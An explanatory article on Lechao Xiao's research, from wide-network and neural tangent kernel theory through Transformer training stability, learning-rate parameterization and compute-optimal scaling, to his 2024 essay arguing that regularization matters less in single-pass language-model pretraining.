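# Lechao Xiao on the Shift from Generalization to Scaling in Machine Learning

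## From harmonic analysis to the theory of very wide networks, 2016 to 2022

Lechao Xiao is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how neural networks behave as they grow. He trained as a pure mathematician, helped build the theory of infinitely wide networks, and later turned to large language models. He argues in his essay *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) that the field's main problem has shifted from generalization (doing well on unseen data) to scaling (getting the most out of more computation).

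A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of units in each layer. Training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, in many small steps that reduce its error, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Training loss is the average error on the data used for training, and test loss is the average error on data the network has not seen. A test loss far above the training loss means the network has overfitted, learning accidental patterns specific to its training examples. Regularization is anything that reduces overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early.

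Developers of large language models predict the loss of a planned model from a scaling law, a curve fitted to smaller training runs. The most popular form, according to *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), is the "Chinchilla" law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens (word fragments) D:

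L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that remains at any scale, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a billion-parameter model. Under that rule, quadrupling the compute allows a model twice as large to be trained on twice as much text.

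Xiao was a mathematician before he moved into machine learning. An older staff profile, Google Research's *Lechao Xiao*, lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Zhejiang University, a doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and an instructorship at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked on harmonic analysis, the study of functions through their wave-like components. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Lechao Xiao* entry dates the doctorate to 2014, with a thesis on trilinear oscillatory integrals under Xiaochun Li. He joined Google Brain through the company's AI residency program, and by 2023 his papers carried the Google DeepMind affiliation. His first well-known paper on neural networks and his later kernel papers draw on his earlier training by splitting a signal into frequencies and analyzing what happens to each.

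### Ten thousand plain layers

By 2018 some of the best image classifiers had hundreds of layers. They depended on residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it, and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) asked whether these techniques make networks better or only make them trainable. So they left both out and studied plain convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

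Very deep networks are hard to train because small effects in each layer multiply. Suppose each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient, the signal that tells the weights how to change, by a factor χ. After 10,000 layers, the variance has been multiplied by about 10^-44 if χ = 0.99 and by about 10^43 if χ = 1.01, so a one percent deviation from χ = 1 is enough to make the gradient vanish or explode. For networks with many channels (the convolutional counterpart of width), the team could calculate χ from the variances of the random initial weights and biases. In what they call the ordered phase, gradients vanish and all the pixels of an image drift toward the same value. In the chaotic phase, gradients explode and the pixels lose their correlation with one another. Very deep networks train on the line between the phases, where χ = 1.

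But χ is only an average. The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches different directions. Their mean square can equal 1 even when the network shrinks most directions and greatly stretches a few. Networks with independent Gaussian weights gradually reach this state as thousands of layers multiply together. Dynamical isometry is the stronger requirement that the whole distribution of singular values lie close to 1.

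Orthogonal matrices meet this condition, since they rotate vectors without changing their length, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. The activation function between layers must not undo this, so the team used tanh, which is nearly linear for small inputs. It was less obvious that a convolution could be orthogonal, but Xiao and his co-authors found a construction in the wavelet literature that generates random filters with the right property.

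On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a 4,000-layer network with well-tuned Gaussian weights was still below 60 percent accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the same network with orthogonal weights reached 95 percent after 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, orthogonal networks fitted the training images perfectly at every depth that ran to completion, but test accuracy fell as depth grew. The deepest network barely beat a fully connected one, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors.

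According to the theory, when a filter's initial weights have equal variance at every position, only patterns without spatial detail persist through many layers. The team therefore put all the initial variance at the center of the filter, which let every spatial frequency pass through. They named this scheme Delta-Orthogonal initialization. With it, networks of 10,000 layers trained in about as many passes over the data as networks of 1,250 layers, and reached 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10.

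The networks that reached 82 percent shrank the image early on to save computation, and a 50-layer network that skipped this step reached 89.9 percent. Beyond some tens or hundreds of layers, extra depth did not improve test accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had solved the problem of fitting the training set, but not the separate problem of predicting well. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably help define a good class of models, as well as making it trainable.

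### Why wide networks train like linear models

Depth had been the difficulty in 2018, but width simplified things. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide network, trained with a small enough learning rate, follows almost the same path as a model that is linear in its weights.

The argument starts from a first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

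f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in θ, though usually not in the input x. The expansion is accurate only near θ₀, and width keeps the weights there. A wide layer's output sums very many small contributions, so each weight has to move only slightly to change the sum by the amount training requires.

Now let r be the vector of errors, prediction minus target, on the training examples. For squared loss and very small steps with learning rate η, the errors obey

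dr/dt = −ηΘr, where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In an ordinary network Θ changes as the weights change, and nobody can solve the equation in general. In the infinite-width limit Θ stays fixed, and the solution is r(t) = e^(−ηΘt) r(0). Along each eigenvector of Θ, with eigenvalue λ, the error simply decays:

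r_λ(t) = e^(−ηλt) r_λ(0)

If one pattern in the data has an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller than another's, the network takes a hundred times as long to learn it. One can therefore calculate the whole course of training in advance from the kernel and the targets.

For a network of width n, the theorem bounds the distance between the network's outputs and the linear model's outputs by a constant times 1/√n throughout training. It requires a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ. In the team's experiments, a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, stayed close to its linearized copy. The discrepancy shrank with width and grew with the size of the dataset.

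Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, raised an obvious objection to treating this limit as a theory of deep learning. An infinitely wide Bayesian network's architecture and settings fix its kernel in advance. Because the data cannot change the kernel, the network cannot learn representations, which is much of what people value in deep networks. The same objection applies to the fixed NTK. Whether this limitation matters for a given network is an empirical question, and answering it required better tools.

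### Where real networks leave the limit

Before 2019, researchers had to derive the kernel of a new architecture by hand, which took weeks or months. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) released *Neural Tangents*, a software library that automates this work. It translates each layer operation, such as a convolution or an activation function, into the matching operation on kernels, so that one definition yields both an ordinary network and its infinitely wide version. The library computes both the NTK and the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which describes the outputs of a random, untrained network and corresponds to training only the last layer.

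In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), again including Xiao, used this library to run a large set of controlled comparisons, mainly on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was a finite network trained with a small constant learning rate and no regularization, the case closest to the theory.

Whether kernels or finite networks did better depended on the architecture. Kernels beat finite networks when the layers were fully connected, and also when a convolutional network flattened its final feature map into a list of numbers. They lost when the convolutional network averaged that map over all positions (global average pooling). The fully connected networks lagged mostly because of random variation between initializations, and averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap. With pooling, averaged groups of finite networks clearly outperformed the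 best kernel. That kernel reached 84.8 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the flattened convolutional design and 62.4 percent for the fully connected one. All three were NNGP kernels, which usually did better than the NTK, even though the NTK is the kernel that describes full training.

Two ordinary training choices broke the match between finite networks and kernels even at large width: a high learning rate and L2 regularization, the penalty on large weights. Both usually improved accuracy. L2 regularization added one or two points throughout, and combining it with early stopping added another 10 to 15 points for the flattened convolutional networks, enough to overtake their kernels. So the finite networks gained most from settings that the linear theory leaves out. (The same two settings are among those whose value Xiao questions in the 2024 essay.)

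Computing time was another obstacle. Building one pooled kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took around 1,200 GPU hours. The computation grows with the square of the number of examples for building a kernel and with the cube for prediction, which rules out exact calculations on datasets near the size of the text collections that language models use.

### How much data each degree needs

If the kernel fixes what a wide network can learn, the next question is how much the network learns from a given number of examples. In *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived exact formulas for an idealized case in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, as it does for fully connected networks.

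Any reasonable function on a sphere in d dimensions can be written as a sum of spherical harmonics, which generalize sine waves to higher dimensions. The degree-1 harmonics are the linear functions, the degree-2 harmonics are quadratic functions with the lower-degree parts removed, and so on. There are about d^k/k! harmonics of degree k. For each degree, the kernel divides a fixed total weight equally among the harmonics, so each high-degree harmonic gets very little.

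For d = 100, there are exactly 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3, and each has a separate coefficient that must be estimated from the data. With 1,000 examples, the kernel can recover the linear part of a target and little else. Learning the quadratic part well takes several times 5,049 examples, and the cubic part several times 171,600. The number of examples needed therefore grows by a factor of about 50 from degree 1 to degree 2, and about 34 from degree 2 to degree 3. Most datasets of this kind are too small for learning the degree 4 part, which has 4.4 million harmonics.

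More generally, when the number of examples m grows like d^r, the kernel learns every degree below r and none above it, and it learns degree r gradually as m passes the number of harmonics of that degree. The unlearned higher degrees act like noise in the targets and like regularization in the kernel, even when the user has added no regularization.

With that combination, adding data can temporarily increase test error. When m is about equal to the number of degree-r harmonics, the examples leave some combinations of coefficients nearly undetermined, and solving for them magnifies any noise. Test error rises to a peak near m = d^r/r! and falls again as m grows further. Because this can happen at every degree, the learning curve can have several peaks. In the example with d = 100, they would be near 100, 5,000 and 170,000 examples.

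The height of the peaks, however, depends on how steeply the kernel's weight drops from one degree to the next. In simulations, the peaks stood out when the weight dropped by a factor of 32 or 128 per degree, but the error fell smoothly when the factor was 8 or 2. The proofs assume that the input dimension d goes to infinity, though simulations with only 24 dimensions matched the formulas closely. The result covers only fixed kernels and inputs spread evenly on a sphere, which real images and text are not, so the predicted peak positions can't be relied on in practical training runs. Xiao and colleagues note that even very simple models have learning curves with structure that naive scaling laws miss, which is still a reason for caution when extrapolating in practice.

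### How convolution changes the order

The order in which a fully connected network learns patterns therefore depends only on their degree. This suits images poorly, because a complicated pattern in an image may involve only a few neighboring pixels. In *Eigenspace Restructuring*, Xiao (2021) worked out how convolution changes this order.

He compares functions of ten inputs, including x₀x₈, a product of two distant inputs, and x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²), a degree-4 function of two neighbors. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples to learn the product and d⁴ to learn the degree-4 function. A suitable convolutional network can learn both with about d² examples.

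The learning index replaces degree and is the sum of a frequency index and a spatial index. The frequency index is the degree scaled down according to the size of the patches into which the network divides its input. The spatial index measures how far apart the interacting patches are by the length of the shortest tree of connections that joins them to the output. A function with learning index s has a kernel eigenvalue of about d^(−s). Learning the function takes about d^s examples, or about d^s units of training time if data are unlimited. The following table gives the indices for the product of two inputs in the same small patch (the last column omits constant factors).

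| Network | Frequency index | Spatial index | Learning index | Examples needed at d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 | 0 | 2 | 65,536 |
| Two convolutional layers | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 4,096 |
| Four convolutional layers | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 | 1,024 |

The reduction applies only to nearby inputs. Two inputs at opposite ends still have index 2 in the four-layer network. A degree-5 function inside a single patch also has index 5/4 + 3/4 = 2, so the theory predicts that the network will learn it at about the same time as the distant pair. A fully connected network would need about 256^5 examples, roughly a trillion, to learn the same degree-5 function. Functions that are both high-degree and long-range still require many examples in every architecture of this family.

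Xiao tested this with 327,680 training examples at d = 256. The fully connected network learned the functions of degree 1 and 2 but failed on the rest. The four-layer convolutional network, under ordinary gradient training, learned the degree-5 local function completely. One prediction was wrong, as the distant pair was learned later than its index implied. Xiao tentatively attributed this to a side effect of the training method.

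Another theorem, from three years before the essay, shows that pooling has an advantage only while data are scarce. Pooling, the step that had separated finite networks from kernels in 2020, averages over w positions. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and it cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of w. With unlimited data, it saves no training time. In the experiment, pooled and unpooled networks had nearly identical errors on every function that the dataset was large enough for them to learn. Xiao remarks that with very large datasets the unpooled network might even be preferable, since it can represent more functions.

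Nearly all this work assumed that data were scarce. Xiao and his co-authors were trying to explain why networks with far more parameters than examples still generalize, and they chose limits that suit that question. The 2019 theorem holds the dataset, and therefore the time needed to fit it, fixed while width goes to infinity. The kernel papers start at infinite width and add examples. A company with a growing compute budget instead raises width, data and the number of training steps together, and has to work out how the learning rate should change as they grow, which is the problem that recipes such as muP address. Lee and colleagues had already seen the linear approximation get worse as the dataset grew, so a network that gains width and data at the same time need not approach their limit.

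## How training settings should change as Transformers grow, 2023 to 2024

Xiao turned to this problem in Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. By October 2024, he described his current focus as "Scaling-centric Machine Learning". He was one of several authors on each of the three papers below.

### Making small models fail like large ones

Teams training large Transformers had reported training failures with settings that had worked in smaller models. Studying these failures was expensive because it meant training the large model again. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that small models fail in the same ways if the learning rate is high enough. Xiao was one of the sixteen authors.

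One of these failures occurs in attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. For each token i the model computes a query vector q_i, and for each token j a key vector k_j. Their match is a number called an attention logit:

z_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h

Here d_h is the length of the two lists of numbers. A softmax function turns the logits into weights that sum to 1. Two tokens with logits of 0 and 2 get weights of 12 and 88 percent. If training doubles the size of both queries and keys, the logits quadruple to 0 and 8, and the second token gets 99.97 percent. When attention collapses onto a single token like this, training can break down. Dehghani and colleagues had run into this problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Their remedy, QK-norm, rescales queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them.

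The other failure occurs at the output, where the model assigns a logit y_i to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is e^(y_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not prevent the logits from all drifting in the same direction. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the logits became very negative late in training and the loss diverged. The developers of Google's PaLM model had already proposed a remedy, z-loss, which adds 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss and so keeps Z near 1.

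To compare remedies, Wortsman and his co-authors trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They defined learning-rate sensitivity as how far the final loss was, on average, above the best of the seven, capping the loss of failed runs at that of an untrained model. Without QK-norm, larger models failed at lower learning rates, but with it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at 0.3. Sensitivity still rose with size, and faster with depth than with width. A longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, also reduced sensitivity, as did "independent" weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Standard software multiplies this shrinkage by the learning rate, while the independent version sets the two separately.

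The team also tried to predict a failure in advance. They recorded the largest attention logit after 2,000 steps in models of several sizes without QK-norm, and found that every run above 10,000 had diverged. From a curve fitted to the smaller models, they predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model and it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value. This was a single prediction, and its threshold came from runs that had already failed. As a partial check, they forced logits of various sizes on a 10-million-parameter model. Its loss worsened at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the loss was worse than that of a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone.

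Attention logits are still a problem in 2026, partly because many developers have switched to Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. *Motif 3* (2026) controlled logit growth under Muon with QK-Clip, which scales down an attention head's query and key weights whenever its largest logit passes a threshold. (A Transformer layer runs several attention heads side by side.) Wortsman and colleagues had found that QK-norm worked better when it normalized each head separately than when it normalized all of them together. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) suggests a likely reason, at least under Muon, which is that joint normalization limits only the heads' combined size, so a few can still grow very large. Normalizing each head separately suppressed this growth. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), QK-norm included learned scaling factors, which kept growing until the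 developers removed them.

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) reused the small-model method to study output logits in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. In their largest model, with 221 million parameters, z-loss cut the sensitivity from 0.412 to 0.109, but at least one run still diverged. They traced the drift to a shared shift in the output embeddings, the vectors that the model compares with its final state to score each token. Z-loss treats only a symptom of this shift, whereas subtracting the average embedding after every step cut the sensitivity to 0.061, and all seven runs converged. The original study covered only slow divergence, but *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) also links growth in output logits to sudden spikes in the loss.

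### Learning rates for wider models

Wortsman and colleagues also tested maximal update parametrization (muP), Yang and Hu's method for keeping the best learning rate the same as a model gets wider. It did that, but neither lowered the loss nor reduced sensitivity. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues examined why such methods work and whether muP is the best of them. Xiao was the second of eleven authors.

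A parameterization is a rule that sets, for each layer, the variance of the initial weights, a fixed multiplier on the output, and the learning rate as functions of the width n. With a good rule, a developer can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

The right learning rate depends on how much the effects of individual weight changes cancel. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so one step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate η. A hidden unit sums n weighted inputs. If the weight changes line up with the inputs (full alignment), their effects add up and the sum changes by about nη, so η must fall as 1/n to keep the change constant. If they are unrelated (no alignment), most of the effects cancel and the sum changes by about √n η, so η only needs to fall as 1/√n.

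Suppose a developer finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works at width 1,024 and then makes the model eight times wider. Under full alignment, the hidden and output layers need a rate of 0.004/8 = 0.0005. The input embedding layer should stay at 0.004 because it looks up a vector for each token rather than summing over the width. If the hidden layers stayed at 0.004, each step would change their outputs eight times too much. Using 0.0005 everywhere would train the embedding eight times too slowly. Under no alignment, the hidden and output layers would need 0.004/√8, or about 0.0014.

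For Adam, muP has the same 1/n rule for hidden layers, but the variance of its initial output weights falls as 1/n² rather than the standard parameterization's 1/n. The reason for the smaller variance is a further assumption that the initial output weights become aligned with changes in the layers below. If that were true, the standard parameterization could not learn features in the infinite-width limit at any stable learning rate. Everett's team dropped the assumption and showed that all four parameterizations they considered can learn features if each layer has the right learning rate.

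They then measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means full. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, the output layer peaked above 0.9 under muP and between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard parameterization. The hidden feed-forward layers never passed 0.8, and the values changed throughout training. Neither assumption matched these measurements, so the team turned to experiment. They trained tens of thousands of Transformers, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using three optimizers, four parameterizations and fourteen widths. The table gives the losses of the largest models trained with Adam.

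| Learning rates | Standard | muP |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 2.625 | 2.727 |
| Per-layer, full alignment | 2.576 | 2.646 |
| The same, with constants tuned at width 1,024 | 2.572 | 2.599 |
| Per-layer, no alignment, tuned constants | 2.575 | 2.590 |

With tuned constants, a 15.3-billion-parameter model using the standard parameterization beat the 26.8-billion-parameter muP model. Earlier comparisons that favored muP had given it per-layer learning rates and tuned constants, but had given the standard parameterization neither. Under the full-alignment rule, the best base learning rate hardly depended on width. For the standard parameterization, it fell with width n as n^(−0.05), or about 10 percent for an eightfold increase in width. The no-alignment rule sometimes gave a slightly lower loss, but the base rate had to be retuned at every width.

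These results are a limited guide to large runs because every model in the main experiments trained for only 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens. The largest model therefore had 0.25 training tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20. Extra experiments with compute-optimal amounts of data suggested that the learning rate must fall faster with width than under the rules above.

The team also found a numerical problem in Adam. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant ε, often 10^-8, to the gradient size it divides by. Gradients shrink as models widen, and once their typical size falls to ε, the denominator doubles and the step is half the intended size. Wortsman and colleagues had seen gradients reach this level, and lowering ε to 10^-15 improved their 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. In the larger sweep, smaller values of ε helped one of the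 other parameterizations substantially but made no difference to the standard one or muP. Everett and colleagues also proposed Adam-atan2, which replaces the division with an arctangent function and needs no ε.

Later studies also found weaker alignment than muP assumes, but they differ on what makes learning rates transfer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, the 1/n rule makes the updates of wide networks too small, and independent weight decay corrects this. With learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ, the weights settle at a size where each update changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). In standard software, independent decay means multiplying λ by eight when dividing η by eight, which keeps ηλ, and therefore the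 fractional change, the same. On this account, muP mostly acts as a longer warm-up.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all sixteen combinations of the four differences between muP and the standard parameterization. Almost all of muP's advantage came from its higher embedding-layer learning rate. With the same embedding rate, hyperparameters transferred about as well under the standard parameterization as under muP, which supports the Everett team's recommendation. Transfer was reliable in some of their models without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. But their models had at most about a billion parameters, and they ran each configuration only once. When they increased data along with model size, weight decay made transfer more fragile, and they leave the correct rule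 for that case open.

### Dividing compute between size and data

Developers must also decide how much data to give a larger model, which a learning-rate rule does not determine. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), by Paquette, Xiao and two colleagues, studied that choice in a model simple enough to solve.

Each data point in their model is a long list of numbers, and the j-th has a typical size of j^(−α). The target is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights j^(−β). These α and β are not the exponents of the Chinchilla law. The learner receives only d random mixtures of the numbers and fits a linear function to them. It trains with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the gradient on a few fresh random examples at each of r steps. Here d stands for model size and r for the amount of data, and the compute is f = rd, up to a constant.

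The loss is roughly a sum of four terms. The first is the error on patterns that the learner has not yet had time to learn, and the second is the error that d mixtures can never remove (the capacity limit). These two correspond to the data and size terms of the Chinchilla law. The model adds SGD noise and a distortion term, which comes from patterns that the random mixing has spread over many directions, where they are slow to learn. α and β determine which terms matter, and this defines the phases. Phase I has three parts and phase IV has two, hence the name "4+3".

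| Phase | Where it occurs | What limits the loss | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Mainly β < 1/2 | Capacity | f^(1/(2α+1)) if α > 1/2; f^(1/2) in one other part |
| II | α > 1/2 and 1/2 < β < α | Distortion | f^(β/(α+β)) |
| III | α > 1/2 and β > α | SGD noise, then distortion | f^(1/2) |
| IV | 1/4 < α < 1/2 and β > 1/2 | SGD noise and capacity | f^(1/2) if α is above about 0.29 |

The best model size is the one at which the noise and distortion terms are equal. In phase III the noise term is r^(−2+1/(2α)) and the distortion term is d^(−1) r^(−1+1/(2α)). They are equal when r = d, whatever the value of α, so model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. This is the Chinchilla rule, and it holds over a large part of the phase diagram.

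In phase II the unlearned patterns matter more than the noise, and the same calculation gives d = r^(β/α). With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the best model size grows as f^0.375, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model 5.6 times as large and 18 times as much data. Phase III calls for ten times as much of each. The best split of compute between model size and data therefore depends on the data and the task, even in this simple setting. Fitting the split from experiments is risky because the measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes the team could reach with a day of computing on one A100 GPU. These results don't establish which phase, if any, describes real text.

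The Chinchilla rule held up well when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked it directly in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They noticed that the parameter counts in the original study differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the models' published dimensions. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately introduced errors and found that multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed error distorts the counts of small models more than those of large ones. Such an added error can arise when researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings. The check reused the original training runs,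 so it supports the calculation but does not show that 20 is right for other data or optimizers.

Paquette and colleagues had suggested that a different optimizer might change the best split in phases III and IV, where SGD noise matters. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues confirmed in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) that the optimizer can matter in the same solvable model. Ordinary momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, left all exponents unchanged. Adjusting the momentum to the model's size improved them when α > 1/2 and moved the best split away from equal growth. It also improved the measured exponents of LSTMs, an older kind of language model.

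It is less clear whether optimizers change the exponents of modern language models. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured different exponents for different optimizers, but only in random-feature regression like that of the solvable model. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* proposes a law in which all optimizers share the same exponents and each has its own multipliers on N and D. Under that law, switching to a better optimizer has the same effect at every scale as increasing parameters and data by fixed percentages. If the exponents differ, its advantage changes as compute grows, and the optimizer that does best in a small experiment may not be the best at larger scale.

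## The 2024 essay: does regularization still matter, and what happens when data run short?

Xiao wrote his essay alone and published it in September 2024. In April 2025 he presented *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* at New York University. The argument starts from a simple identity:

test loss = (test loss − training loss) + training loss

The term in brackets is the generalization gap. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao calls the last term the approximation error, but textbooks use that phrase for the error of the best function the model could represent. If training stops early, a large model has a high approximation error in Xiao's sense but a low one in the textbook sense.

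The identity always holds, but which term is larger depends on the regime, and Xiao distinguishes three. In the classical regime, the model is too small to fit its training data perfectly. As it grows, the training loss falls but the gap widens, so the test loss follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest at an intermediate size. In the "second descent", the model has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data. The training loss is close to zero and almost all the test loss comes from the gap, yet larger models generalize better. Most of Xiao's work on very wide networks was an attempt to understand this regime.

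He calls the third regime "skydiving". Here the data far exceed what the model can absorb, the gap is close to zero, and the test loss keeps falling as model and data grow. Xiao puts the pretraining of large language models (their initial training on general text) in this regime. If there is no gap to close, regularization loses its original purpose, and the way to improve the model is to use more compute.

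The gap is close to zero because developers usually show the model each piece of text only once. The weights at any step depend only on earlier batches, so the next batch is as new to the model as test data. The loss on that batch, measured before the model learns from it, therefore equals the test loss on average. In Xiao's experiments the training and test loss curves stayed together even when he increased model size 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold. But the same reasoning applies to a model of any size as long as the text is fresh, so overlapping curves don't prove that the model is too small to memorize its data.

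Komatsuzaki (2019) had already argued, in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, for a single pass (epoch) over a larger dataset, at a time when developers trained GPT for 100 epochs and BERT for 40. He compared ten passes over 45 million tokens with one pass over 450 million. The single-pass model took 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the ten-pass model, which had taken 65,000. Regularization only slowed single-pass training.

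### L2, weight decay and dropout

Xiao admits that his conclusion about regularization "may be obvious to many", but he tests it on three standard techniques. He tries each one on an image classifier and on language models. The language models are Transformers trained on C4, a collection of web text, and most are trained with 20 tokens per parameter.

L2 regularization clearly helped the image classifier. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached a test accuracy of 0.764 with L2 and 0.703 without it. Training accuracy was lower with L2, at 0.807 compared with 0.856, so L2 narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 0.153 to 0.043. The next table gives the final test losses of four Transformers with 151 million parameters.

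| | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without L2 | 2.980 | 2.952 |
| With L2 | 2.975 | 2.983 |

L2 alone made almost no difference, while weight decay alone lowered the loss by 0.028. Adding L2 to weight decay eliminated that improvement, which Xiao doesn't explain. Each figure comes from one run, so differences as small as 0.005 may well be noise.

Weight decay helps and L2 doesn't, although both pull weights toward zero. The two are equivalent for plain SGD, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out. L2 adds λθ to the gradient of a weight θ, and a step with learning rate η then shrinks the weight by the fraction ηλ. But Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the L2 term, by that gradient's typical size. If one weight's gradients are usually 100 times larger than another's, L2 shrinks that weight by a fraction about 100 times smaller. AdamW,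 which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes as the standard reference optimizer for language models, applies the decay directly to the weights and shrinks them all by the same fraction.

That explains why the two behave differently, but not why weight decay helps a model that isn't overfitting. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that weight decay lowers the training loss and makes training more stable when training is nearly single-pass. An ordinary regularizer raises the training loss in exchange for a smaller generalization gap. Kosson and colleagues' account, in which weight decay sets the relative size of each update, offers one explanation.

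If weight decay mainly controls training, a constant coefficient may be the wrong choice. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes multiplying the coefficient by the current learning rate divided by the peak rate, so that the pull of the weights toward zero weakens near the end of training. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* reports that a similar rule, which makes the coefficient proportional to the learning rate, produces better models and steadier weights.

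Dropout, which randomly removes some of a network's features at each training step, is a cleaner test because its only common use is as a regularizer. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout had the lowest loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Even using dropout only during the first 35 percent of training made the models worse. When Liu's team later fine-tuned BERT for several epochs on a small question-answering dataset, they turned dropout back on.

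These results support Xiao's view of pretraining. His own image and language experiments are weaker evidence for his explanation, because the two differ from each other in architecture and type of data as well as in the number of passes. Testing whether repetition makes regularization useful requires training the same kind of language model on both fresh and repeated text.

### Learning rate and batch size

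The other two techniques, large learning rates and small batches, are indirect. Many researchers believe they regularize a network by adding noise to training, which steers the weights away from solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly.

Xiao first reproduced the usual result for learning rates with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Large and small rates both brought the training error to zero, but large rates gave a lower test error, and the best rate was close to the largest stable one. With language models, the best rate was far below the stability limit. This remained true when he replaced the AdamW optimizer with Lion, changed the batch size or model size, or removed QK-norm, weight decay, or the warm-up and learning-rate schedule. Runs near the limit ended with a worse loss even though their loss curves were smooth, so visible instability was not the cause. Xiao notes that Wortsman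 and colleagues' experiments had already shown the same pattern.

The batch-size result is less secure. On ImageNet, with 100 passes over the data, smaller batches gave a higher training error but a lower test error, as expected if small batches act as a regularizer. Xiao then trained language models of 19 million and 151 million parameters with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences, each 512 tokens long, and tried eleven learning rates for every batch size. The best loss at each batch size followed a U-shaped curve, with very small and very large batches doing worse than those in between. He repeated only the 19-million-parameter runs with five random seeds. He tentatively suggested that the noise from small batches interferes with optimization, but left the cause of the U-shape open.

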